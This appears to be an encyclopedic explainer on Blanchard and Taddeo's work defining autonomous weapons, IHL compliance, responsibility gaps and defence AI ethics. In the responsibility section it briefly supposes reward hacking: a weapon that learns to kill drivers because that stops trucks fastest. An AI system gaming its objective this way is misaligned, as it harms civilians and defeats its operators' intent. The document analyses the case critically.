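# Alexander Blanchard on defining autonomous weapons and governing military AI

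## Who Blanchard is and how Blanchard and Taddeo define autonomous weapons

Alexander Blanchard is a political theorist who studies the control of autonomy in weapons and how organisations govern military AI. According to the staff profile *Dr Alexander Blanchard*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard holds a senior research post in the institute's Governance of Artificial Intelligence Programme, has a doctorate in political theory from Queen Mary University of London and was previously an assistant lecturer in science and technology studies at the University of Copenhagen. Before joining SIPRI, Blanchard was the Dstl Digital Ethics Fellow at the Alan Turing Institute in London; Dstl is the British defence ministry's science and technology laboratory. The International Committee of the Red Cross's biography, *Alexander Blanchard*, also mentions a joint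 project with the UN's disarmament office on the security risks of civilian technologies with military uses. Mariarosaria Taddeo, who co-wrote much of the work on weapons, is a philosopher who held posts at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Turing Institute when the two published their paper on definitions in 2022.

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is, roughly, a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Whether an army may use one depends on international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. The rule of distinction allows attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Necessity requires that force serve a legitimate military purpose, and proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva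 Conventions requires the protocol's member states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful.

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 states parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The talks began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts has held them since 2017. The US Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that the group adopts its reports by consensus, so one delegation's objection can hold up a sentence. For most of its existence, the group could not agree on how to define autonomous weapons.

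### Twelve official definitions

In *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) collected 12 definitions from states, NATO and the ICRC, most issued between 2012 and 2020. They note that 30 states had endorsed a ban on autonomous weapons by August 2020. Without a shared definition, it was unclear which weapons those states wanted to ban.

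The US and ICRC definitions have a low threshold, which weapons already in service can meet. Both describe what the machine does. In 2012 the US Department of Defense defined an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The ICRC's 2016 definition refers to "autonomy in its critical functions", which are selecting targets (searching, detecting, identifying and tracking) and attacking them (any use of force that neutralises, damages or destroys). Norway used similar verbs in 2017 but excluded highly automatic weapons that work within tight limits of space and time.

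Britain, France and China set a much higher threshold for autonomy. In 2018 the UK Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". France in 2016 required a "total absence of human supervision" and added that such weapons "do not currently exist". China in 2018 listed five characteristics: a lethal payload, no human intervention or control at any stage of the task, no way to terminate the device once it has started, killing regardless of conditions and targets, and learning that carries the device beyond human expectations. China's list is the strangest of the three because a weapon that kills regardless of target breaks the rule of distinction whether or not it is autonomous, so a government that renounces it gives up nothing the law allowed. The Chinese army already had a much broader description, from 2011, of a weapon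 that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically.

Taddeo and Blanchard object to high thresholds on practical grounds. The UK could easily keep its declaration that it had no plans to develop or acquire autonomous weapons, because no machine of the time understood a commander's intent. The ministry remained free to build weapons that pick and strike targets on their own, since its definition did not count those as autonomous. The British campaign group Article 36 had made the same point in 2018, and an article from Air University, the US Air Force's academic centre, described the American definition as more realistic than the British one. The UK had also adopted NATO's definition of autonomous systems without withdrawing either of its own.

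Defining a weapon before it exists lets regulators get ahead of engineers. Taddeo and Blanchard acknowledge this advantage but object that the approach is paternalistic and may hamper innovation. This objection is the weakest part of their case, because preventive bans are meant to hamper innovation, and even Russia conceded, when it argued against new rules in 2017, that states had agreed to such bans before. Their better reason is that attention and promises go to hypothetical machines instead of existing ones.

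In 2022 Taddeo and Blanchard supported their argument by claiming that AI systems were very unlikely to gain the cognitive capacities in the British definition. That claim is now less convincing. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan 2026) describes a company's plans for "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. It is now debatable whether such an agent "understands" a commander's direction. The British phrase therefore no longer excludes every machine, and there is no way to tell from it which machines it includes. This is a different problem from the one Taddeo and Blanchard found, and arguably a worse one for a legal text.

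Taddeo and Blanchard extract four recurring features from the 12 texts: autonomy, adapting capabilities, human intervention and control, and purpose of use. Autonomy is central to all the definitions, but only the French and Chinese ones mention learning, though NATO's reference to "acquired knowledge" comes close. The definitions from Canada, Israel, Germany, the UK and NATO state no purpose of use. Taddeo and Blanchard excuse NATO's omission because NATO was defining autonomous systems in general, but the same reason could excuse Canada's. Israel's entry is hardly a definition; its delegate objected to saying that machines "decide" anything, on the grounds that people always make the decisions.

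Of these gaps, Taddeo and Blanchard worry most about the failure to mention learning. They criticise the US and ICRC definitions for this too, though they otherwise rate them as the most comprehensive. A weapon that keeps learning after deployment changes from the version reviewers tested, which makes an Article 36 review hard to complete and the weapon's behaviour hard to predict. They also take up the scholar Heather Roff's objection to the word "select" in the US definition. If selecting a target does not include detecting it, then a human presumably does the detecting, and the definition avoids much of the ethical problem through its wording.

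### Why autonomy and human control are not opposites

Germany defined LAWS, the lethal kind of AWS, as systems that "completely exclude the human factor" from decisions about their use, and France's definition required that they have no link to the chain of command. Under either definition, a weapon under human control cannot be autonomous. Taddeo and Blanchard distinguish autonomy from control. They hold that autonomy depends on whether the machine needs another agent to step in while it does its task. Control is people's ability to choose the machine's targets and area in advance, watch it, override it, or decline to deploy it. A ship's gun that finds and fires at incoming missiles by itself, while an officer holds a cut-off switch, is highly autonomous and also under control. The US directive calls such weapons "human-supervised autonomous weapon systems", a term Taddeo and Blanchard approve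 of.

The separation lets people ask how much control they ought to keep before they know how capable the machines will become. Russia had argued in 2017 that humankind's understanding of these weapons was too approximate for preventive restrictions. Taddeo and Blanchard reply that the desirable level of control can already be discussed.

In practice the two affect each other. An officer who has a switch but only two seconds to react has little control. This fits Taddeo and Blanchard's view that control varies with the situation. They cite earlier work by SIPRI and the ICRC, in which control depends on the weapon's settings, the environment and the interaction between human and machine. A label such as "human-supervised" establishes very little until someone has examined all three.

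### The 2022 definition, clause by clause

Taddeo and Blanchard define an autonomous weapon system (AWS) as an artificial agent that can at minimum "change its own internal states to achieve a given goal" in a changing environment, without the direct intervention of another agent. It may also have "some abilities for changing its own transition rules". An AWS is deployed to exert kinetic (physical) force against an object or a human being, and can "identify, select or attack" the target without another agent's intervention. It may operate with or without human control. A lethal AWS is one whose goal is to exert kinetic force against human beings.

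The technical terms come from computer science and the philosophy of information, chiefly from a 2004 paper by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders. An internal state is the configuration of the agent at one moment. A transition rule fixes which configuration comes next. In symbols, if *s* is the present state and *x* is what reaches the agent from outside, then

next state = *f*(*s*, *x*),

where *f* is the transition rule. An agent is autonomous, in Floridi and Sanders's sense, if it can move to a new state without a direct prompt from outside. It is adaptable if its interactions can change *f* itself. Take an interceptor battery whose state is a list of incoming objects with their estimated speeds, and whose rule is to fire at whichever will arrive soonest. As the list updates, the state changes. If the battery also revises its way of ranking threats after a miss, the rule has changed.

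Taddeo and Blanchard want both thresholds to be binary, so that an agent either has the ability or lacks it, though agents that have it can have it to different degrees. Their example of an internal state, the weights of a neural network (the numbers that training adjusts), shows how hard this is. The weights also determine how the network turns an input into an output, which makes them part of the transition rule. Floridi and Sanders solve this by fixing a level of description before they classify anything, but two engineers who choose different levels could then classify the same drone differently.

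The definition excludes landmines, which Taddeo and Blanchard class as automatic because a mine explodes when someone steps on it and pursues no goal. A mine with a timer that disarms it after a month is a less clear case, since it changes state without an outside prompt. But it still does not adjust anything in order to hit a target, so the definition's phrase about achieving a goal probably excludes it too.

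A missile defence system that runs on fixed rules counts as an AWS under this definition. Taddeo and Blanchard describe almost exactly this case, in which a sensor detects an incoming object and an algorithm fires to destroy it, as an AWS without adapting capabilities. Described so briefly, the system sounds much like the mine, which also responds to a trigger. The difference must lie in the goal and the feedback, since the system tracks the object, updates its estimate and may fire again. If it defends only against missiles, it is an AWS but not a lethal one.

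A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. One that refines its recognition of vehicles as it flies meets every clause of the definition, including the optional one about transition rules. If the manufacturer instead trains the recognition software and freezes it before launch, the drone no longer changes its rules in the field, so under a strict reading of the definition it lacks adaptability. Yet it could still mistake a bus for a target in a way that nobody foresaw. The clause on transition rules does not cover unpredictability that comes from learning completed before deployment.

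### One word: "or" or "and"

The definition in the 2022 paper says "identify, select **or** attack". When Taddeo and Blanchard quote it in later papers, they write "and attack". This one-word change affects whether whole classes of weapon meet the definition.

| Weapon | What it does without a human | With "or" | With "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun turret that flags intruders; a soldier picks one and fires | Identifies | AWS | Not an AWS |
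| Missile that homes in on a tank a pilot has chosen | Attacks | AWS | Not an AWS |
| Rule-based missile defence in automatic mode | Identifies, selects, attacks | AWS | AWS |
| Loitering munition that searches an area for targets | Identifies, selects, attacks | AWS | AWS |

Most guided missiles of the past half-century count as autonomous weapons if the definition uses "or". The US definition excludes them. The Council on Foreign Relations says it does not cover fire-and-forget bombs, or even loitering munitions that wait for the right moment to strike a target a person has designated. The rest of the 2022 paper fits "and" better. Taddeo and Blanchard praise the US directive for distinguishing semi-autonomous weapons, which need a human to select targets, and that distinction would be lost under a strict "or". They also say that a system counts as an AWS if its "selecting and attacking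 functions" are autonomous, even when someone else steers it.

Still, "or" is a defensible choice. In 2019 the CCW expert group listed autonomy in the "identification, selection or engagement" of targets among the essential characteristics of the weapons it was discussing. A soldier who fires at whatever the turret flags may add little judgement of their own, but only a definition with "or", rather than "and", would cover the turret.

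### Is it neutral, and is it too broad?

Taddeo and Blanchard call their definition value-neutral, meaning that it is not based on any policy aim and does not imply that anyone should or should not use these weapons. They offer it in response to a 2017 prediction by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, that both proponents and opponents would look for definitions that served their own interests.

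The claim holds for the definition's wording, which contains nothing like China's "indiscriminate effect", a criterion that builds a legal wrong into the meaning of the term. The claim is weaker for the choice of features. Taddeo and Blanchard include adaptation because it complicates prediction, legal review and responsibility, which are ethical and legal reasons for preferring one technical criterion to another. No definition can be neutral in its effects either. Under this definition, ships with automatic missile defence carry AWS, and a government whose navy relies on such systems will negotiate accordingly. UNIDIR warned about that kind of behaviour, and careful drafting does not prevent it.

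The navy's case also raises the question of how broad the definitions are. Nathan Wood argued in 2023 that the US and ICRC definitions are much broader than many who rely on them realise. The same point applies to Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, which counts both rule-based and learning systems as autonomous. The risk is that someone shows that a learning weapon is unpredictable and wrongly concludes that all AWS are, including an interceptor whose rules an engineer could inspect.

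The ICRC gave the best defence of a broad definition in 2016, arguing that including existing weapons lets people study what makes some of them acceptable. Taddeo and Blanchard add that including a weapon does not condemn it, since they treat autonomy, adaptation and control as matters of degree and leave the question of which combinations are permissible to later work. This is a fair answer, but if nearly everything interesting depends on the degrees, the definition itself does rather little to distinguish between weapons. One alternative would be a separate category for AI-enabled weapons, whatever their autonomy. It would include a human-fired missile with a learned target recogniser and exclude a rule-based interceptor, so it would address worries about unpredictability much better than worries about handing the decision to kill to a machine.

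The United States has objected to using any technical criterion. In a submission to the United Nations, it defended its focus on the machine's function and warned that criteria based on how sophisticated a machine's reasoning is may become obsolete as the field advances. Taddeo and Blanchard's criterion is fairly safe from this, because a machine's ability to change its own rules is an abstract property rather than a particular technology. The frozen loitering munition is a harder problem for their criterion than obsolescence.

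### Official wording in 2026

The CCW expert group has also had trouble with "or" in its definition. Its November 2024 draft, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, covered systems that "identify and/or select" a target and engage it. A later draft left out "identify". The chair had restored the word by the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, which requires a system to "identify, select, and engage" a target. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors the talks, recorded the change. The requirement to engage excludes software that only recommends targets. SIPRI made this point about an earlier draft, citing the decision-support systems that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza.

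On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a characterisation by consensus, in paragraph 25 of its report. It describes a LAWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operating the system. The ICRC had called the July draft of the paragraph "workable and principled" in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The characterisation is not law, and Türkiye stated for the record that it regards the paragraph as descriptive. Ziegler reports that in November the treaty's members could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

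Taddeo and Blanchard's definition rules out intervention by "another agent", which can be a machine, whereas the CCW wording in paragraph 25 rules out only intervention by a human. The difference matters if a command program picks targets and sends drones to hit them. If an AWS must select "and" attack its targets without another agent's intervention, no single drone is an AWS, because the program did the selecting. Taddeo and Blanchard could reply that the program and the drones together make up one agent. The CCW wording doesn't need that step, because it already covers a combination.

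Taddeo and Blanchard also differ from the group in judging whether a weapon is lethal by the purpose for which someone deploys it. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates just before the adoption that what matters is what a system can do, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on design purpose or primary function, according to a United Nations transcript. An interceptor that a navy deploys against missiles, but that could also shoot down a crewed aircraft, seems to be a LAWS on the chair's reading but is not lethal in Taddeo and Blanchard's sense.

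The paragraph's core wording does not mention adaptation, the feature whose absence Blanchard and Taddeo most regretted. The group addressed unpredictability elsewhere in its report, by requiring that people be able to understand a system's use and anticipated effects. That may be a better place for it, since the requirement also covers the drone whose software does not change.

The new wording also has problems. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari regrets that it drops the phrase "functionally integrated", which in earlier drafts had limited the characterisation to components that a weapon needs in order to work. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, another confirm it and a third unit fire, and the roles can change from hour to hour. Under the new phrase, "operating together", it may not be possible to say in advance which pieces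 make up the autonomous weapon, and equipment that merely could feed a targeting cycle might need a legal review. The chair maintained that the two phrases mean the same thing. Sari doubts this with good reason, because parts can operate together without anyone having designed them to.

The UK warmly welcomed the report at a preparatory meeting the week after its adoption, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The UK has thus joined a consensus on a characterisation that requires no understanding of anyone's intent.

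The United States revised its directive in January 2023 and kept the core of the definition, a weapon that can select and engage targets once activated. The revision changed "a human operator" to "an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) called some of the changes to definitions and terms problematic, but Sari (2026) points out that the directive defines an operator as a person. The directive is wider than Taddeo and Blanchard's definition in one respect. The annotated text by Scharre (2023) shows that the directive extends to non-kinetic force, so it can cover an autonomous jammer, which their definition cannot.

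In July 2026, while the Pentagon was reviewing the directive again, Tan questioned its notion of a "specific target group". Under the directive, a weapon that strikes a group chosen by a human is only semi-autonomous, and one example of such a group is a particular formation of enemy tanks. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at such a formation 20 minutes after aircraft have spotted it. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and the directive does not make clear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one. The CCW chair drew a similar line between a group that the personnel have identified themselves and a class of targets within which the system chooses, and the scattered tanks do not fit clearly into either category. The swarm was an AWS from launch under Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, which uses "or", but if the definition used "and", the swarm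 may have become an AWS on the way.

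## Whether autonomous weapons can meet the rules of war, and who is responsible for them

Blanchard and Taddeo's case against lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) depends on how well anyone can predict what an AI system will do after a soldier has switched it on. They call the limits of such prediction the predictability problem. The problem includes cases where a weapon does better than expected, because the commander still did not know what it would do.

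Some of the uncertainty is technical. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that machines that learn may develop strategies that baffle their programmers. Reward hacking is a modern example, in which a system maximises the score its designers gave it without achieving what they wanted. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can also make a classifier confidently mislabel it, and there are too many possible changes for engineers to test them all. These problems can occur even if a weapon does not learn in the field, so a loitering munition with frozen software can also be unpredictable.

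The remaining uncertainty is operational and comes from the surroundings. Taddeo and Blanchard borrow an example from Arthur Holland Michel's 2020 report for UNIDIR, in which a drone maps a network of tunnels by itself. Even if the drone is reliable and its software well understood, the people who launch it do not know what is in the tunnels, so they cannot predict exactly what it will do. In war, an enemy may also change tactics in response.

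Taddeo and Blanchard concede that predicting everything is logically possible, but they call it intractable because too many variables can combine. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a battlefield, such as whether it is raining or whether the bridge is still up, already give more than a billion combinations. But nobody tests an airliner in every combination of weather and load either, and a commander mostly needs a limit on the harm rather than a prediction for every case. Taddeo and Blanchard allow in a note that payload and range can set such a limit. For example, a drone with fuel for ten minutes cannot hit a village an hour's flight away, whatever it has learned.

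### Distinction and due care

In *Predictability, Distinction & Due Care in the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), Blanchard and Taddeo apply the problem to the rule of distinction. In steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Non-combatants are immune from attack at all times.
2. An attacker respects that immunity only if the attacker can rely on the weapon to identify, select and engage legitimate targets.
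3. Because of the predictability problem, nobody can rely on a LAWS in this way.
4. So the use of LAWS does not respect distinction.

Due care is combatants' duty to take precautions, and to accept some risk themselves, to spare civilians. A patrol can meet this duty by moving closer to a house before firing. A commander who sends a LAWS instead keeps the patrol out of danger, and may not know which precautions would help, because nobody knows how the machine will go wrong.

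Nathan Wood (2025), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, rejects the second step. Wood argues that distinction restricts attacks, not weapons as such. Additional Protocol I forbids means of combat that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, but a commander can direct a weapon at such an objective even if the weapon makes mistakes, just as a commander can direct a bomb, which cannot tell soldiers from civilians at all. The test for an AWS is therefore whether it is predictable enough for a particular mission. An anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes farm machinery for armoured vehicles may be lawful in an empty desert and unlawful among wheat fields at harvest time.

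Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside and a few dozen more in the offices next door. Wood assumes that proportionality would permit up to 20 civilian deaths. A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers, whose uniforms it recognises reliably. It would also kill three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the commander may use the drone. Since attackers must also minimise civilian harm, the commander would normally have to choose it over the bomb.

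A natural objection is that the drone singles out the cleaner, whereas the bomb kills the cleaner incidentally. Wood answers that a drone is not an agent and so does not attack anyone. The commander attacks, and the target is the same building in both cases. Wood seems right about who acts, but the answer is less satisfying given that the commander knows the weapon will aim at some people because they are holding mops. Wood also admits that some scholars, and the International Criminal Court, would count even the bomb as a breach of distinction.

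The example also assumes something that Blanchard and Taddeo deny, namely that the commander knows how the drone will err. Suppose instead that it usually kills four civilians, but that there is a one-in-twenty chance of its getting into the offices and killing 40 more. The expected toll is

0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 44 = 6.

That is still below the seven or eight people the bomb would typically kill, although the bad case is far above the limit of 20. A commander could deal with this by confining the drone to one building, the kind of limit Wood recommends. The harder problem is when nobody can estimate how likely the bad case is. With a learned target recogniser in an unfamiliar city, "one in twenty" may be a guess, and then the commander cannot do the weighing that Wood's argument depends on. Blanchard and Taddeo are right about weapons like that, but they have not shown that their objection applies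 to every LAWS.

Wood answers Blanchard and Taddeo by name only in a note, arguing that their definition is much narrower than Wood's because it requires an AWS to have learning or other capabilities that eventually make it unpredictable. In fact, their definition makes learning optional. The misreading is partly understandable, because Taddeo and Blanchard also call adaptation a key feature of AWS. Still, correcting it helps Wood's case more than theirs, because their objection does not apply to the rule-based weapons that their own definition includes.

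### Necessity and the enemy soldier

Distinction mainly protects civilians. Blanchard and Taddeo's other 2022 paper on conduct in war, *Jus in bello Necessity, the Requirement of Minimal Force, and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, concerns necessity, which also protects soldiers. On a permissive reading of necessity, soldiers may kill enemy soldiers whenever this serves a legitimate military purpose. Under the stricter requirement of minimal force, they should not kill if wounding or capturing the enemy would serve the purpose equally well. Someone then has to judge how much force is enough, often at the last moment, and a LAWS leaves no human in a position to do so.

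Elsewhere Taddeo and Blanchard are more cautious about necessity. They write that a LAWS used against combatants could conceivably comply with the principle, because some just war theorists hold that a "supreme emergency", in which a community's survival is at stake, justifies any means. They find this implausible in practice because these emergencies are rare, and because LAWS could have such advantages over human soldiers, in speed for example, that commanders would too easily judge them necessary. The warning about abuse is fair, but requiring a supreme emergency is an odd test, since armies may ordinarily attack enemy soldiers without a threat to national survival.

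The law is also less demanding than a rule of minimal force. It protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender or whose wounds leave them unable to defend themselves. Wood argues that machines can recognise dropped weapons and raised hands. Wood also argues that attackers' legal duties depend on the information reasonably available to them, so a pilot is not required to notice what an infantryman in the trench would see. Blanchard and Taddeo can accept this and still say that morality requires more than the law does.

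Blanchard and Taddeo are more sceptical of objections based on jus ad bellum, the rules on when going to war is justified. Critics such as Noel Sharkey and Peter Asaro fear that AWS will make war more likely by keeping a country's own soldiers out of danger. In another 2022 paper, Blanchard and Taddeo call this concern pressing but reply that a government that neglects the alternatives to war breaches the rule of last resort whatever weapons it has. They also argue that nobody can calculate proportionality across a series of wars that have not happened.

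### The responsibility gap

Taddeo and Blanchard regard it as settled that an AWS cannot take the blame for killing the wrong person, because it has no intentions and blame means nothing to it. In their 2022 paper on moral responsibility, they ask which human can take the blame instead, starting from four traditional conditions. The person must have intended the effect, caused it by their decision, understood the likely effects and their moral weight, and been free to choose otherwise. They leave the condition about freedom aside because it raises the same questions with or without AI.

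AI causes trouble for the other three. Suppose an officer deliberately launches a drone and the launch leads to a death nobody foresaw. The officer did not necessarily intend the death and had no chance to weigh it beforehand. If the same is true of the designers and the generals, there is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no human can fairly bear moral responsibility.

Some philosophers doubt that the responsibility gap is real or important. Wood (2024), replying to Isaac Taylor, maintains that in almost all cases some human is obviously responsible for the decision to deploy and for everything that follows from it. Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend the use of killer robots within just war theory and deny that responsibility is the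 crucial moral question. Wood is surely right about foreseeable harm, which is probably most of the harm. But "everything that follows" includes harm nobody could have foreseen, and Taddeo and Blanchard think it unfair to hold an officer responsible for that harm merely for giving the order.

Taylor proposed holding organisations responsible, particularly those that design and develop lethal autonomous weapons. Taddeo and Blanchard reply that the engineers, contractors and officers behind a weapon may not know what the whole project is doing. They therefore do not share an intention, and blaming the group would be unjust to members who had no such intention. Taddeo and Blanchard think it would be worse to hold a minister or general responsible on the group's behalf, because that person would be chosen for their job title and might become a scapegoat.

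Under the existing doctrine of command responsibility, commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes if they had effective control over those subordinates, knew or should have known of the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. Taddeo and Blanchard doubt that anyone has effective control over a machine whose behaviour nobody foresaw. They also expect senior officers to know less about the machine than the people below them, because detail gets lost as information moves up the chain of command, though they admit better reporting could fix this.

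The remaining option is what Luciano Floridi calls faultless responsibility, in which everyone whose actions contributed to a harm is fully responsible for it, whether or not anyone was careless, which gives them all a reason to take more care. Taddeo and Blanchard prefer this approach, but it does not assign blame or praise, which they consider essential to any remedy. Investigators may also be unable to trace the contributors if the software is opaque or the state keeps its records secret.

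### The moral gambit

Taddeo and Blanchard propose that people can volunteer to accept responsibility for whatever an autonomous weapon does, foreseen or not. The volunteers do this before an operation, knowing that the weapon may behave unpredictably and hoping that nothing goes wrong, and they take the blame if something does. Taddeo and Blanchard call this a moral gambit. Nobody may be ordered to make it or required to by their post. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, by contrast, proposed in 2015 that senior commanders accept such responsibility as a non-negotiable condition of their office. Everyone who intentionally takes part in the weapon's design, development or use makes the gambit, not only the officer who launches it.

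Taddeo and Blanchard recommend that armed forces buy interpretable systems, assess their predictability, train the people who decide on their use, and keep the relevant information traceable, so that the choice is informed. Their other four recommendations are to justify each use, minimise the risk of lethal effects, set up redress for mistakes, and audit both the weapons and how the organisation acquires and deploys them.

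An army officer who declines the gambit while a convoy is approaching lets down the unit and may be passed over for promotion. If refusing has these consequences, accepting is only partly voluntary, which is a serious problem for a theory that relies entirely on voluntary acceptance.

Suppose an officer sends an AWS to disable trucks on a supply road, and it kills a driver. Since Taddeo and Blanchard classify an AWS by its purpose, this one counts as non-lethal even though it killed someone. The officer was allowed to take the gambit, provided the risk of a lethal outcome had been as low as possible. Whether the gambit is needed to hold the officer responsible depends on how the driver died. If the weapon fired at an engine and a fragment went through the cab, the death was foreseeable, because trucks have drivers. The officer is then responsible in the ordinary way for having weighed that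 risk well or badly, and the gambit isn't needed.

Suppose the weapon had learned that trucks stop soonest if it shoots the driver, which is an example of reward hacking. If nobody intended or foresaw this, the officer's acceptance of responsibility is supposed to close the gap. But it can do so only once, because after the first death the tactic is a known risk, and an army that used the same weapon again could hardly call it non-lethal.

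Classifying by purpose also makes the permission broader than it sounds. According to Wood, the vast majority of AWS in use or under development are for destroying equipment such as tanks, ships and aircraft. An army can say its purpose is to destroy the tank, which would make the weapon permitted even though the crew will probably die.

Even where the gambit is allowed, accepting blame in advance may not make the blame fair. Kiener posed a dilemma for Champagne and Tonkens that seems to apply to Taddeo and Blanchard too. Blame implies fault. An officer who was at fault, for instance by skipping a test, can fairly be blamed without having agreed to it. If the officer was not at fault, agreeing to be blamed does not make the blame fair, just as confessing to a crime does not make an innocent person guilty.

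Taddeo and Blanchard hold that the gambit may be permissible for non-lethal weapons, so by their own standard an officer who made every recommended check and then had bad luck did nothing wrong, even by gambling. People probably can't take on blame at will, only something weaker. Kiener (2025) defends a "strict moral answerability" that does not depend on fault, and argues that taking responsibility may be a power people have, like the power to consent. In the truck case, the officer would owe the driver's family an account of what happened, without counting as a wrongdoer. That fills part of the gap, but Taddeo and Blanchard wanted blame and praise as well.

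### Why the gambit stops at lethal weapons

Taddeo and Blanchard forbid the gambit for LAWS because the officer would be gambling with other people's lives. They think this reason is enough in the case of civilians. Combatants are a harder case because, on a common view, they give up their right not to be killed, so it may not seem to matter whether a human or a machine kills them. Taddeo and Blanchard accept this view for the sake of argument but reply that combatants give up the right only on terms that bind both sides equally. One is that nobody will target them wantonly or carelessly. They infer that soldiers expect any enemy who kills them to do so intentionally, and not through a machine's unintended behaviour or a lost gambit.

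Taken literally, this would rule out much ordinary warfare. Artillery shells scatter, so a gunner who aims at one trench may unintentionally kill soldiers in the next. Few people would say that the gunner had broken the terms on which soldiers fight. The ICRC remarked in 2019 that the environment triggers an autonomous weapon at a time and place unknown to its user, but this is just as true of a mine. Wood's *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024) extends the point to rifles, which jam more often in sand and less often when a marine keeps them clean. Wood argues that a weapon can be reliable only for a particular task, place and user.

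Taddeo and Blanchard's paper gives a partial answer by distinguishing a malfunction, which someone could and should have prevented, from behaviour that emerges when a system is working correctly and that nobody could have anticipated. The scatter of shells is different from both, because gunners have tables for it. The ban on LAWS can therefore exclude artillery if it is based on technical unpredictability, for which there are no tables. A ban based on operational unpredictability would also cover mines and many homing missiles.

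A ban based on technical unpredictability is narrower than the one Taddeo and Blanchard announce. It covers a drone that finds people with an opaque learned recogniser, at least until testers can predict its behaviour roughly as well as gunners' tables predict where a shell will land, but not a sentry gun programmed only to fire at anyone who crosses a marked line. The sentry gun is predictable, and it would be terrible to put one near a village because it would fire at any villager who crossed the line. Taddeo and Blanchard write at one point that nobody can take meaningful responsibility for LAWS "insofar as" these are unpredictable in how they choose and engage human targets. In their conclusion they call the deployment of LAWS morally unacceptable without that qualification, but their argument supports only the qualified claim.

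### How armies treat blame

Even if the gambit is sound, it needs an army that will hold people to it, and Bartlomiej Chomanski, a philosopher at Adam Mickiewicz University, objected in 2023 that armies have a poor record of doing so. On 29 August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. That December the Pentagon said it would punish nobody. Chomanski also cites a 2014 Amnesty International report on Afghanistan, which found that US military justice relies heavily on soldiers' own accounts and lets commanders decide whether a case goes to trial, even when their own judgement may be in question. If the military punishes nobody for ten deaths that people caused directly, it is hard to believe that it will pursue an officer whose autonomous weapon destroyed the wrong warehouse.

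One could reply that Taddeo and Blanchard describe an ideal, and that people behaving badly does not show the ideal is wrong. Chomanski anticipates this reply and answers that nobody would need ethics audits in an ideal world, so the recommendations must be meant for real armies. Chomanski grants that the gambit has some force even if nobody enforces it, since officers may hold themselves responsible and outsiders may blame them.

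Chomanski's other objection is that the gambit might make officers too cautious. If they expect blame for a failed deployment but none for holding back, they may leave an AWS unused when it would have saved lives. Chomanski compares this to the US Food and Drug Administration, whose critics say it delays useful drugs for the same reason. Henry Miller, who led the agency's review of genetically engineered insulin, recalled that a supervisor agreed the evidence was compelling but refused to approve the drug after only four months, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

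There is less evidence that armies behave like this. Chomanski points to the UN peacekeepers who did not stop the Srebrenica massacre in 1995, and to the reluctance of later missions to use force, but concedes that fear of blame was at most one cause among several. Taddeo and Blanchard also want some caution, since a weapon that nobody can predict should not be used. Whether an army ends up too lenient or too timid will depend largely on what happens to an officer who loses the gambit. Taddeo and Blanchard discuss only moral responsibility and do not specify a penalty.

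## Ethical principles and risk assessment for defence organisations

By the time individuals decide whether to take the moral gambit and accept responsibility for what a weapon does, a defence organisation has already decided what to buy, how to test it and who may use it. Blanchard has co-written several papers for such organisations, mostly with funding from the British defence ministry.

### Five principles that stop short of weapons

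Taddeo, McNeish and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence*, sort military AI by purpose, because software is easy to repurpose. Support uses include back-office work, logistics and network protection. Adversarial and non-kinetic uses are mainly defensive or offensive cyber operations. Adversarial and kinetic uses range from software that helps soldiers find targets to LAWS. Each category adds ethical requirements to those of the one before. For example, software for a cyberattack must be as transparent as software for ordering supplies, and its users must also keep control of it and avoid escalation.

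Support uses of AI raise problems too. Software that recognises employees by how they move a mouse can keep intruders out, but it also puts the whole staff under surveillance. If AI takes over testing other software, the people who used to do it may lose the skill to check the AI's work.

The five principles cover support and non-kinetic uses only. The co-authors left weapons to a later stage of the project.

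Under the principle of justified and overridable uses, an organisation weighs risks against benefits before it adopts AI. It must also justify a decision not to adopt it, since not using a useful system has drawbacks. Someone must be able to reverse either decision. A cyber operation must respect the rules of war, and Taddeo and colleagues concede that proportionality is hard to apply when an attack destroys data instead of buildings.

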